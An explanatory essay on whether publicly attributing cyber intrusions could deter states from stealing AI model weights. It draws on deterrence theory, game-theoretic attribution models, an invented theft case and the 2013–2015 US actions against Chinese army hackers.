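# Whether attribution can deter states from stealing AI model weights

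## What it means to deter weight theft by attribution

Attribution, in computer security, means judging who carried out an intrusion and which state, if any, sponsored it. Governments often keep these judgements private. Public attribution means announcing one, for example in a ministerial statement, a technical advisory that lists the intruders' tools, a sanctions notice or a criminal indictment. The United States and its allies have used it for more than a decade against hackers who work for other states, partly in the hope that exposure and its consequences would discourage further intrusions. The weights of advanced AI models are a newer target. Unlike most stolen data, a copied model may carry recognisable traces of its origin wherever it later runs. Whether those traces could help deter a state from stealing weights depends on what deterrence requires and what the traces prove.

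### What a copy of the weights is worth

Model weights are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until an AI model performs well. The finished file holds most of what the developer paid for. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wanted to rebuild such a model would need the computing power, the training data and the techniques. Someone who copies the file needs much less. RAND lists the computing power to run the model, which it put at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model's architecture, the structure set before training, which the thief might work out from the weights.

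*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with know-how, such as a better training method, which is found in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though it can then improve several generations of models. Someone who steals a weight file can run or adapt it immediately, without further research. The weights may also reveal some of the know-how used to produce them.

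It is less certain how much a state would gain from stealing weights. In a forum post (*Dave Banerjee's Shortform*), Dave Banerjee doubts that the weights alone would teach a thief much about AI research. He also doubts their resale value if downloadable models are only a couple of months behind the best closed ones. If a copy is worth less, a smaller threat would outweigh the gain from stealing it. But these doubts apply mainly to a copy's commercial value. An intelligence service that wants a particular capability now, without the developer's monitoring and refusals, may care little that a public model will match it in a few months.

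A threat to punish weight theft has to work before the thief acts, because a penalty that comes after the copying can hurt the thief but cannot make the weights secret again. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that openly released models cannot be recalled, and that users can get round their built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. The same is true of stolen weights. A government might persuade a thief to surrender one disk and never learn whether a second existed. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024, though neither leak was a proven theft by a state.

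### Punishment and denial

To deter someone is to persuade them not to act by changing what they expect to happen if they do. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder, whose main work on the subject is *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), drew the standard distinction between two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after the act, while deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, or to yield little if it succeeds. Schaub (2009) treats both as ways to change how an adversary compares what it expects from defiance with what it expects from compliance. The deterrer can either increase the penalty for defiance or reduce its benefit.

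For weight theft, punishment would mean sanctions on the firm that uses the stolen model, charges against the hackers, the expulsion of diplomats, or retaliation in kind. Denial would mean a network that two terabytes of data cannot leave unnoticed, or weights that work only on the developer's own hardware. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* explains denial with the example of a parked car. Cameras, anti-theft devices and an empty back seat all make a thief more likely to try another car. Similarly, a state that gives up on the best-defended AI developer may turn to the second-best.

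Deterrence by punishment requires knowing who the thief is, whereas deterrence by denial can work without attribution, as a lock does against a thief whom nobody ever identifies. Officials who speak of deterring theft by attribution therefore nearly always mean punishment. A technical advisory that names an attacker is a partial exception, because it also gives other defenders information about what to block and so contributes to denial. Denial is narrower than defence, because a defence deters only if would-be thieves know of it or at least suspect it, so a secret alarm may catch an intruder without deterring anyone.

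Deterrence also differs from compellence, which is the use of threats to make someone do something or stop something already under way. Scholars generally regard compellence as harder. A state can comply with a deterrent demand, such as "Do not take our weights", by doing nothing, without admitting that it ever had a plan. A compellent demand might be "Delete the copy and withdraw the product". Withdrawing the product would be visible and embarrassing, and nobody could verify the deletion. The two are easy to confuse in practice because governments usually accuse hackers in the middle of a long campaign. An accusation may then aim to end the current operation, prevent the next one, or both, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

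### What a threat of punishment needs

The victim has to notice a theft before attributing it. This is harder with weights than with physical goods, because the original stays where it was. The trade publication SecurityWeek points out that an advanced intruder can copy the file and leave without altering it, so someone could misuse the weights without the developer's knowledge. However, frontier models (the most capable of their time) run to terabytes, and RAND regards that size as an advantage for the defender, because it makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor. The size helps only if someone is watching the outbound traffic. A thief who expects to go unnoticed has no reason to worry about how large the penalty is. Formal models represent this by multiplying the penalty by the chance of incurring it.

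Someone must then link the theft to a party whose behaviour the punisher wants to change. How strong the evidence must be depends on the response. A criminal conviction requires evidence that holds up at trial, whereas a diplomatic protest requires only that the government be confident enough to risk being wrong.

The punisher must also be able to hurt the thief, and in weight theft the punisher and the victim are different parties. AI developers are private companies. They can close accounts and file lawsuits, but they cannot freeze a bank's assets or bar a foreign firm from buying chips. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI assets as the most important measure they considered. Several of its authors disclose that they work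 for companies that sell AI security services, though they do not list a deterrence strategy among the recommendations that are good for their business. The first evidence of a theft is likely to be in a company's logs, but a government has the power to punish the thief, so deterrence depends on the company's willingness to report a breach it might prefer to keep quiet.

Credibility is the attacker's belief that the punishment would come. Even a strong country's threats can lack it. Sanctions on a large firm also hurt its customers and suppliers, some of whom live in the punishing country, so the attacker may doubt that the sanctions would be imposed. An attacker that has seen earlier accusations lead to no punishment will also take the next one less seriously.

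Deterrence also requires assurance, the condition people most often forget. An article at E-International Relations describes deterrence as a threat combined with an offer, stated or implied, of a better state of affairs if the adversary refrains. A state that expects trade restrictions and public accusations whether or not it steals has little reason to hold back. Mistaken attribution also undermines assurance. If a government punishes a firm that trained its own model, other firms learn that avoiding theft won't protect them, and the threat becomes less effective against those who might have heeded it.

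### Five facts inside "proof of theft"

For stolen weights, "proof of theft" covers at least five separate findings, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to each.

| Fact | What it asserts | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Someone entered the developer's network without permission | Network forensics: login records, malicious software, altered accounts |
| Exfiltration | A copy of the weights left the network | Records of file access and outbound traffic; indirectly, a match with a model found elsewhere |
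| Possession | A particular firm or agency holds or uses the weights | A fingerprint or watermark match; intelligence from inside that organisation |
| Operator | A particular person or group took the copy | Forensics, where tools and servers recur from earlier intrusions; intelligence sources |
| State direction | A government ordered or sponsored the operation | Chiefly intelligence sources: intercepted messages, payments, informants |

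Network forensics examines what an intruder left behind on the victim's machines. Intelligence sources provide evidence from the attacker's side, through intercepted communications or people with access. The third kind of evidence comes from the model itself, and researchers use the two main terms for it loosely. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) proposes a clear distinction between them.

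A fingerprint is a feature the model already has, such as a pattern in its weights or answers, so the developer does not need to prepare anything in advance. An examiner compares the suspect model with the original and judges whether they are too similar for coincidence. The conclusion is generally a matter of probability.

A watermark is a mark that the developer deliberately puts in a model before any theft. The developer keeps a secret key that lets a detector find the mark later. For example, only the marked model might give a particular odd reply to a rare and odd question.

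Both tests can wrongly match an unrelated model or miss a true copy that someone has altered. An examiner who has the suspect file can compare the weights directly, but one who can only query an online service has to judge by its replies. Those replies can mislead if the model was distilled, meaning trained on another model's outputs, because it may resemble its source even though nobody took the source's weights. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reported in September 2026 that American agencies treat distillation as a separate grievance.

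Proving one of the five facts does not necessarily prove the others. A match shows that a party has the model, and so that a copy got out, but the source could be an employee with a disk or a careless business partner rather than an intruder. An intrusion does not prove that the weights were stolen, since intruders may spend months in a network and take only email. Identifying the hacker does not establish who gave the orders, since some hackers work for a ministry during the day and for themselves at night. A government may also know from an intercepted message that a foreign service ordered the theft without knowing which of the service's contractors carried it out.

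### An invented theft

Suppose a developer called Aldermoor has a model whose weights take up two terabytes. In May, an engineer notices that someone has been using a colleague's login at night from a rented server abroad. The login records go back forty days, and investigators find malicious software on two machines, which puts the intrusion beyond dispute.

The stolen login could read the server that stores the weights. Aldermoor keeps records of outbound traffic for only fourteen days, and these show about 50 gigabytes of encrypted data leaving each night, or 700 gigabytes in all. At that rate, forty nights would have been just enough to copy the whole file. Aldermoor suspects that the weights were taken but cannot show it, because nobody can decrypt the traffic, which might equally have been source code and recorded meetings.

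In December a foreign firm, Tessaly, launches a chat service. Aldermoor questions it several thousand times and finds that its replies closely resemble those of Aldermoor's own model and include the ones its watermark should produce. This is strong evidence of possession. It also strengthens the evidence of exfiltration, since the weights evidently left Aldermoor's control, although they may have left through a cloud company that held a second copy. Tessaly replies that it bought the model in good faith from a broker. Aldermoor has little evidence of who the operator was, because the malicious software is a type that criminals sell to anyone and whoever rented the server paid with a stolen card. It has no evidence of state direction.

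The company can show who has the model without knowing who took it. Its government may have more evidence, such as an intercepted message in which a foreign officer discusses the delivery of the stolen weights. The message would nearly establish who directed the theft, but the government would be reluctant to publish it because doing so would show the officer's service which of its channels is insecure.

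Because of these gaps, the evidence might support sanctions against Tessaly, the beneficiary (the party that uses what someone stole), but it would not support an indictment of any hacker. If the foreign state were accused, the public would have to trust a source it cannot see. Whether sanctions on Tessaly would deter that state depends on how much its intelligence service cares about Tessaly's fortunes, which cannot be learned from the watermark or the logs. If the intelligence service had kept the model for its own analysts on a closed network, there would have been no chat service to question, leaving Aldermoor with its login records and 700 gigabytes of unreadable traffic.

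## How attribution enters a deterrent threat

A state that considers stealing model weights has to estimate how likely the victim's government is to identify it correctly, how likely that government is to punish a culprit it has identified, and how much the punishment would hurt. Multiplying the three gives the expected penalty:

expected penalty = probability of correct attribution × probability of punishment after attribution × cost of the punishment

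Suppose a stolen model is worth 20 to the state and sanctions would cost it 100. If the chance of attribution is one half and the chance of punishment after attribution is one fifth, the expected penalty is 10, so the state expects to gain from the theft. Making attribution certain would raise the expected penalty to 20, which only equals the model's value. Doubling the chance of punishment would have the same effect. If the chance of attribution, the chance of punishment or the size of the sanctions is close to zero, raising the other two adds almost nothing to the expected penalty.

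A government's willingness to punish depends on how sure it is of the culprit, and that depends partly on who else might have done it. The chances of attribution and punishment are therefore neither separate nor fixed, though they were treated that way above. Several researchers have studied the consequences using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

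### A defender who cannot be sure

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives the fullest model. In the model, one of several attackers may get a chance to attack a single defender. Each attacker alone knows what a successful attack would be worth to it. The defender sees only a signal, which represents everything its investigators can find out, such as which systems the intruder targeted, where the servers were, and how the malicious code was written. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. It benefits from retaliating against the guilty party, though never enough to make up for the attack, and retaliating against an innocent party leaves it worse off than doing nothing.

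The signal can mislead the defender in three ways. In a false alarm, the defender perceives an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack, as Iran did for over a year while the Stuxnet worm damaged its centrifuges and its engineers blamed faulty parts. In misidentification, the defender blames the wrong party. In 1998 three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US Department of Defense networks. The department attributed the intrusions to Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to originate.

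All three errors could occur with model weights. A developer might mistake a distilled model for a stolen one, fail to notice two terabytes of weights leaving its network, or blame a foreign government for a theft by criminals who later sold them to a firm in that country.

Baliga and colleagues show that each side's best strategy is a cutoff. They set the cost of suffering retaliation at 1 and measure the attacker's gain, x, against it. Attacker i attacks if

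xᵢ > Σₛ (πᵢˢ − π₀ˢ) · rᵢˢ

Here πᵢˢ is the probability that the defender sees signal s if i attacks, π₀ˢ is the probability that it sees the same signal if nobody attacks, and rᵢˢ is the probability that it retaliates against i after seeing s. Σₛ means adding up the results for every possible signal. The total is how much attacking raises i's risk of punishment. The subtraction expresses the need for assurance, because the total is zero if i faces the same risk whether or not it attacks.

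The defender retaliates against i after signal s if

yᵢ > 1 − βᵢˢ

where yᵢ is its benefit from punishing i if i is guilty, and βᵢˢ is its belief, given the signal, that i is guilty. Since the cost of a wrongful retaliation is also set at 1, the right-hand side is the expected cost of a mistake. A government with a benefit of 0.4 needs to be more than 60 per cent sure before it acts, while one with a benefit of only 0.1 needs to be more than 90 per cent sure.

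To see how the two rules work together, suppose there are no false alarms and the defender notices half of all attacks. Its benefit from a correct retaliation depends on circumstances the attacker cannot see, and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. If the defender is 60 per cent sure of the culprit, it retaliates only when its benefit is above 0.4, which happens one time in five. The attacker's risk of retaliation is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10, so it attacks whenever the gain is more than a tenth of the penalty.

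| Belief in guilt (β) | Benefit needed to retaliate (1 − β) | Probability of retaliation after detection | Attacker's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

From the top row to the bottom, the defender's confidence rises by half, but the attacker's risk quadruples. The simple formula doesn't capture this because it leaves the probability of punishment unchanged when attribution improves. In the model, better evidence works mainly by making the defender more willing to act. However sure the defender became, the cutoff could not rise above 0.5, because half of all attacks go unnoticed. A state that valued the weights at more than half of what it would lose from the penalty would therefore steal them in every row of the table.

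### Hiding behind a more aggressive attacker

The table holds β fixed, but in the full model β depends on how often each attacker attacks. Suppose the evidence fits two states equally well. If they attack equally often, each bears half the suspicion. If one starts attacking three times as often, the other's share falls to a quarter, so the quieter state can attack at less risk and may do so more often. Baliga and colleagues find that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, every attacker attacks at least as often as before, and usually more.

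They see the same logic in Russian operations that imitated other states. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics while using North Korean internet addresses, when North Korea was already suspected of earlier attacks. In an extension of the model, the attackers most worth imitating are those that are already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence pointing to them is so convincing. China's reputation for hacking therefore makes a Chinese culprit easy to believe in and gives other thieves a reason to route their traffic through China. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga suggests that someone who wanted to start a war between America and China would have every reason to stage a hack that looked Chinese.

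### When better evidence strengthens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues prove that better attribution deters more attacks under certain conditions, and they give examples where it deters fewer.

Their general test is whether the new evidence would lower any attacker's cutoff if all the attackers kept behaving as before. If it would not, then no attacker attacks more often than before once everyone has adjusted. A second theorem describes one kind of change that always passes this test. Suppose an attack by i sometimes produces a signal after which the defender would not retaliate against i. If better investigation replaces some of those signals with one after which the defender would retaliate against nobody except i, deterrence cannot get weaker.

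Detecting more attacks therefore strengthens deterrence if the newly detected ones leave evidence that would never bring retaliation on anyone else. For example, if Iran had found a technical feature unique to American attacks, watching for it would have deterred the United States without putting other states at risk of retaliation. Better detection also helps when the chance of noticing an attack is unrelated to how well the evidence identifies the attacker. Reducing false alarms helps too, because each remaining alarm is more convincing. For stolen weights, this favours a fingerprint test that rarely matches an unrelated model, even if it misses some real copies.

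A defender may be better off missing an attack entirely than detecting it without being able to identify the attacker. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* argues that if a government is reluctant to respond to some attacks because they are so hard to attribute, ignoring them makes attribution more certain for the attacks it does detect. In the 1998 case, the evidence could equally have come from teenagers or from Iraq, which gave Washington less reason to act against Iraq. If teenage intrusions had left no trace, the same evidence would have pointed more clearly to Iraq.

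### When better evidence backfires

Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the attackers are hard to identify. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical example in which Iran faces attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia. At first, Iran misses a third of the attacks from each. The Israeli attacks it detects leave evidence pointing to Israel, but Saudi attacks sometimes leave the same evidence. A second kind of evidence comes only from Saudi attacks. Iran retaliates when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. The first kind of evidence makes it about 76 per cent sure that Israel did, so it retaliates against Israel on that evidence and against Saudi Arabia on the second kind. Both states therefore hold back some of the time, with Israel taking 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia taking half.

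Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Iran can no longer be sure enough to punish Saudi Arabia on that evidence, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Because Saudi Arabia is now so active, evidence pointing to Israel becomes less convincing, and Iran's confidence that Israel is responsible falls to two thirds. Iran therefore retaliates against neither state, and both attack whenever they can.

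Seeking too much certainty can also weaken deterrence, even with a single attacker. Suppose the United States responds to attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers, although it sees such evidence a quarter of the time when no attack has occurred. Investigators then discover that only North Korean hackers use a certain snippet of code. Finding the snippet proves that North Korea attacked, but they find it in only a quarter of attacks. When the server evidence appears without the snippet, they trust it less, because a real attack might well have included the snippet. In this example, the probability of retaliation after server evidence alone falls from two thirds to one third, and the probability that North Korea attacks rises from a quarter to a third. Baliga and colleagues conclude that further refining evidence already strong enough to trigger retaliation is usually a mistake.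 This holds only if attackers have some idea of how good the defender's evidence is.

Fingerprints of model weights could create two problems for attribution. A match on a commercial product might reveal an unnoticed theft without showing whether the firm, its government or an unrelated broker took the file. And once officials expect a match, they may doubt an accusation that lacks one, which would help a spy agency that runs its copy on a closed network.

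### Committing to a response in advance

So far the defender has decided what to do only after seeing the evidence. By then the attack is over, so the defender has no reason to consider how its response affects the attacker's decision. Baliga and colleagues show that a defender deters more attacks if it can bind itself beforehand, for instance through a military doctrine that commanders must follow. Such a defender commits to retaliate more often after at least some signals, but it may do best to retaliate less often after weak ones. When the threat works, fewer attacks happen, so a larger share of weak signals are false alarms. In one example, commitment raises the probability of retaliation after strong signals from a half to three quarters and lowers it after weaker signals from a half to zero.

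Commitment also changes which attackers the defender should focus on. The defender gains most by threatening states it can easily identify and states that are close to being deterred, and these may not include the most aggressive ones. A state that wants a frontier model badly enough to accept any likely sanction would be a poor target for a tougher policy, even if it steals often.

The choice of penalties also affects deterrence. In the model, adding a harsher option to the defender's existing ones always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because a defender who is unsure of the culprit may choose the mild response when it would otherwise have used the harsh one. By this reasoning, indicting hackers who will never stand trial could reduce deterrence if the indictment replaced sanctions, but would add to it if the defender would otherwise not have responded.

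### When it is rational to tolerate an attack

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models the decision whether to accuse an attacker as a "Blame Game." An attacker chooses whether to attack, and the victim then chooses whether to blame it. An attacker is vulnerable if blame and whatever follows it would hurt it. Some attackers are not vulnerable, perhaps because the victim has no suitable way to respond. Some victims know which kind of attacker they face and can attribute the attack convincingly, while others have to guess.

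An attacker that is not vulnerable always attacks, since nothing the victim does can hurt it. A vulnerable attacker that expects blame attacks only if its gain, G, is greater than the loss from being blamed, l. If the victim is too unsure to accuse anyone on a guess, a vulnerable attacker holds back when k > G/l, where k is its estimate of the chance that the victim knows enough to accuse it. This is equivalent to the simple formula, in which the attacker holds back when the expected penalty, k × l, is greater than the gain.

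A victim that knows its attacker is vulnerable always assigns blame. If it knows the attacker is not vulnerable, it weighs the harm from silence, N, against the harm from a useless accusation, c. Silence may bring public anger at the government's inaction. A useless accusation may make the victim look weak, reveal how it gathers intelligence or provoke a further attack. When N is smaller than c, tolerating the attack is rational even though the victim knows who did it. Edwards and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why Syria stayed silent after Israel destroyed a nuclear site that Syria was building. Syria probably knew who was responsible, but accusing Israel without retaliating would have damaged Syria's reputation.

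A victim that has to guess should blame its suspect if the probability that the suspect is vulnerable is greater than

(C − n) / (g + C)

where C is the cost of wrongly blaming an attacker it cannot hurt, n is the cost of silence while it remains unsure, and g is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker. With C at 6, g at 4 and n at 1, the victim needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. If public anger raises n to 4, 20 per cent is enough. Political pressure can therefore produce an accusation without any new evidence. It can also work the other way: if a developer keeps the theft of its weights quiet, almost nobody will press the government to act.

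Edwards and colleagues conclude that victims rarely benefit from improving their own attribution, and that it is more effective to reduce the attacker's gain or increase its loss from blame. This conclusion fits attackers that are not vulnerable to blame, although reducing the gain does not help against them either. It is less convincing for vulnerable attackers, because a victim known for good attribution raises k, and a high enough k prevents the attack. The model also has only one possible attacker, so it leaves out the Baliga model's central complication.

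### Whether a warning can deter

A government might try to deter theft by announcing how strongly it could retaliate. It can rarely prove such a claim about cyber weapons, because a weapon often depends on a software flaw that the target would repair after a demonstration. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) examines whether unproven claims can still help the defender. In the paper's game, the defender is either strong or weak at retaliating and can claim to be either without penalty. The attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack. The defender then gets an imperfect indication of whether an attack occurred.

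An earlier version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019), shows that fully honest signalling is impossible, because if attackers believed every claim, some defenders would gain by lying. But attackers can still learn something from a mixture of truth and bluff. In one outcome, strong defenders always claim to be strong and weak ones sometimes make the same claim. With one set of parameter values, this reduces the probability of attack from 0.772 to 0.715. The reduction is modest, and the defender in this example has poor evidence, since its alarms go off in 80 per cent of attacks but also in 45 per cent of cases where nothing happened.

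With other values, signalling raises the probability of attack from 0.260 to 0.729, yet leaves the defender very slightly better off. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence". The defender benefits because more attacks mean fewer retaliations against an innocent party, and because the additional attacks come mostly when the defender is strong and gains most from hitting back. However, the result assumes that retaliation makes up for 90 per cent of the attack's harm when the defender is strong and 70 per cent when it is weak. A developer's government could hardly expect that after a weight theft, which no retaliation can undo. Unlike cyber weapons, sanctions can also be used openly and repeatedly, so a government's record of imposing them may convince an attacker more than its words do.

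Welburn and colleagues find no outcome in which attacks stop completely when attribution is imperfect. If nobody ever attacked, the defender would treat every alarm as false and never retaliate, which would make attacking safe.

### The debate over the attribution problem

These models grew out of an argument about whether deterrence could work in cyberspace. In 2010 William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defence, said that a computer virus, unlike a missile, generally has no return address. He warned that identifying an attacker might take months, if it was possible at all. The political scientist Richard Betts was among those who thought this difficulty was a major reason deterrence works poorly in cyberspace.

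Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, argued that attribution is a matter of degree and that governments often have enough of it to deter. He distinguished three audiences. The victim's government needs high confidence but can draw on informants and intercepted messages as well as network forensics. The attacker knows what it did but can never be sure how well its deception worked. The public may need to be convinced that retaliation is just, and the effort to convince it can expose secret sources. After North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, many technical experts doubted the American accusation. A press leak suggesting that the United States had access to North Korean networks reduced those doubts but revealed a sensitive source.

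Nye also acknowledged that attribution can take a long time and that first impressions can be badly wrong. Many people at first blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had traced it to a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. In his view, uncertain attribution does little to hinder deterrence by denial.

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), described attribution as "what states make of it" and said it depends on judgement and skill as well as technical evidence. Nye reports their argument that a government with more technical talent is better at both uncovering others' operations and hiding its own. Baliga and colleagues agree that attribution is partly strategic, but object that even Rid and Buchanan concentrate on the technical side and neglect how one attacker's behaviour changes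 suspicion of another.

Jon Lindsay's *Tipping the Scales* (2015) analyses the problem in terms of costs and benefits. According to Edwards and colleagues, he concludes that deterrence works for high-value targets, while defence and denial are a better investment for low-value ones. Frontier weights seem to be high-value targets, though their value also increases what a thief stands to gain. Baliga and colleagues cite Martin Libicki's *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009) on whether to answer a cyberattack by means other than a cyberattack, which is part of the debate over how a government should respond once it has identified a culprit.

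Identifying an attacker may not reveal what the attacker was trying to do. *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* argues that analysts struggle to judge how culpable an attacker is because cyber operations have several stages and purposes and cause harm indirectly. It argues that deterrence nonetheless requires a timely, clear and proportionate response. An intruder found on a developer's network before taking any files might be after weights, source code or email. The intruder's aim is clearer once weights have been stolen.

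### Whether retaliation is worth it

The main limit of the Baliga model is its assumption that a defender who knows the culprit always has something to gain by retaliating (in the notation above, y is never negative). Baliga and colleagues assume this deliberately, to separate the effects of uncertain attribution from the older question of whether threats are credible. They suggest that the gain might come from disrupting an attack still in progress, building a reputation that prevents later attacks, or satisfying a desire for revenge.

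After a weight theft, there may be no attack left for retaliation to disrupt. Retaliating would still improve the government's reputation somewhat, but the cost of imposing sanctions could outweigh that gain, making the net benefit negative. If the benefit in the worked example is equally likely to lie anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, raising the defender's belief in guilt from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts the attacker's cutoff from 0.05 to 0.20. Both cutoffs are half those in the table. If the benefit is always negative, the defender never retaliates, however strong its evidence is.

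The Sony case suggests that such reluctance is a practical concern. The United States publicly blamed North Korea, but Edwards and colleagues point out that it had no comparable target to hit there and that a stronger response risked escalation. It imposed sanctions that they describe as largely symbolic. They also note that it responded with restraint to Chinese thefts of government personnel records and intellectual property, even though sources close to the government described its ability to trace intrusions as excellent.

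## The charges against Chinese army hackers and the 2015 Obama–Xi agreement

American restraint towards Chinese hacking had one apparent exception. Between February 2013 and September 2015, a security company accused a Chinese army unit of stealing trade secrets, prosecutors charged five of its officers, and the White House created a new kind of sanction. China's president, Xi Jinping, then agreed that his government would not steal secrets for the benefit of Chinese companies. By mid-2016 one large security company was seeing about 90 per cent fewer Chinese intrusions than two years before. People who think that attribution deters tend to cite this case first. Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, came to the opposite conclusion. Much of the disagreement is about timing, because the fall in intrusions seems to have begun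 more than a year before Xi's agreement.

### Naming Unit 61398

The first detailed accusation came from a private American security company, Mandiant. Its report *APT1* (2013) described a group of hackers that the company had tracked through the networks of 141 organisations since 2006. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat".) The group stayed in a victim's network for an average of 356 days in the cases where Mandiant could measure it. It took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one victim in ten months, more than three times the size of the weight file in the invented Aldermoor case.

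Mandiant first worked out where the hackers were. Over two years its analysts watched them log in to their attack servers 1,905 times. In 97 per cent of those sessions the keyboard was set to simplified Chinese, and nearly all the internet addresses were Chinese. Mandiant traced the hackers to four large networks in Shanghai, two of them serving the district where Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has a twelve-storey building.

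Mandiant then matched the group to Unit 61398. The unit required its staff to know English and network operations, and 87 per cent of the group's victims had their headquarters in English-speaking countries. China Telecom had supplied the unit with special fibre-optic lines, citing national defence. Nobody had seen inside the unit's building, and Mandiant acknowledged one other possibility, which it thought unlikely, that a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work just outside the unit's headquarters.

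This was strong evidence of intrusion and exfiltration, and good circumstantial evidence of who the operator was. If the operator was an army unit, then the state had directed the theft. The evidence of possession was weak. Mandiant could show that the victims' industries matched those China considered strategic, but it could not show which Chinese firm had received which blueprint.

As a private company, Mandiant could not threaten punishment either. It aimed for denial by releasing more than 3,000 technical indicators, such as domain names and traces of malicious software, so that other companies could block the unit. Mandiant expected the unit to change its methods in response and hoped only to make its operations harder for a while.

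### Charging five officers

In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398. These were the first American charges against known state hackers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists 31 counts and six victims: five companies in nuclear power, metals and solar energy, and a steelworkers' union. One of the companies, U.S. Steel, later filed a trade complaint.

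Prosecutors tried to link the thefts to the Chinese firms that could profit from them, a link Mandiant lacked. While Westinghouse was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a state-owned company, one officer allegedly stole its pipe designs and later the emails of the executives handling the relationship. Another allegedly took SolarWorld's cost figures and its lawyers' letters during a trade dispute over Chinese solar panels. The most direct link was a third officer, whose unit had allegedly assigned him to do programming for a state-owned company, including a secret database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries.

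In the indictment, American investigators claimed they could tie named individuals to particular thefts, but no court has tested those accusations. The heaviest charges carried up to 15 years in prison, but American police would first have to arrest a defendant. In practice, the officers could no longer travel safely. Prosecutors neither named nor charged the state-owned companies, which lost nothing.

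Brookings' *Will the United States impose cyber sanctions on China* recounts that Beijing reacted to the charges by suspending talks with Washington on cyber issues. But Groll (2015), writing in September, found little evidence that the charges had changed what Chinese hackers did. He quoted James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert at a Washington think tank. Lewis thought the charges had irritated the Chinese, but he reported wide dissatisfaction with the failure of American deterrence. By November, Goldsmith and Williams note, Lewis was saying that the indictments had had "an amazing effect in China". A threat of sanctions and Xi's visit to Washington came between the two remarks.

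### Threatening the companies that benefit

The legal basis for the threat was *Executive Order 13694*, which Barack Obama signed on 1 April 2015. It lets the US Treasury freeze the American assets of people responsible for serious cyberattacks from abroad, and bars those people from entering the country. It also covers companies outside the United States that receive or use trade secrets they know hackers stole, if the theft poses a significant threat to American security or the economy.

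That clause made the operator's identity less important, because a large exporter probably has assets in America, while an army officer in Shanghai may have none. The standard of proof is also lower than in a criminal case. The Treasury secretary decides after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of state, and need not warn the target. The clause still requires knowledge of the theft, so in the invented case, Tessaly's claim that it bought the model in good faith from a broker would be a defence.

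The order named nobody, but at the end of August officials told reporters that they were preparing to use it. *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft* (Paletta and Davis, 2015) reported that officials expected to target about five companies, though the White House had not made a final decision. *U.S. readies sanctions against China for cyber-spying* (CIO, 2015) reported that the package excluded the recent theft of records from the US government's personnel office, which officials regarded as traditional spying. Goldsmith (2015) criticized the public deliberation in the title of *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*.

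Xi was due in Washington within weeks. On 16 September Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Chinese officials hurried into negotiations, and the United States did not impose the sanctions.

### What the two governments agreed

The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) sets out the agreement of 25 September. Neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Ministers would meet twice a year to review how each side had answered the other's requests for help with investigations, and the two governments would set up a hotline. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome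 list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) repeats the commitment in the same words.

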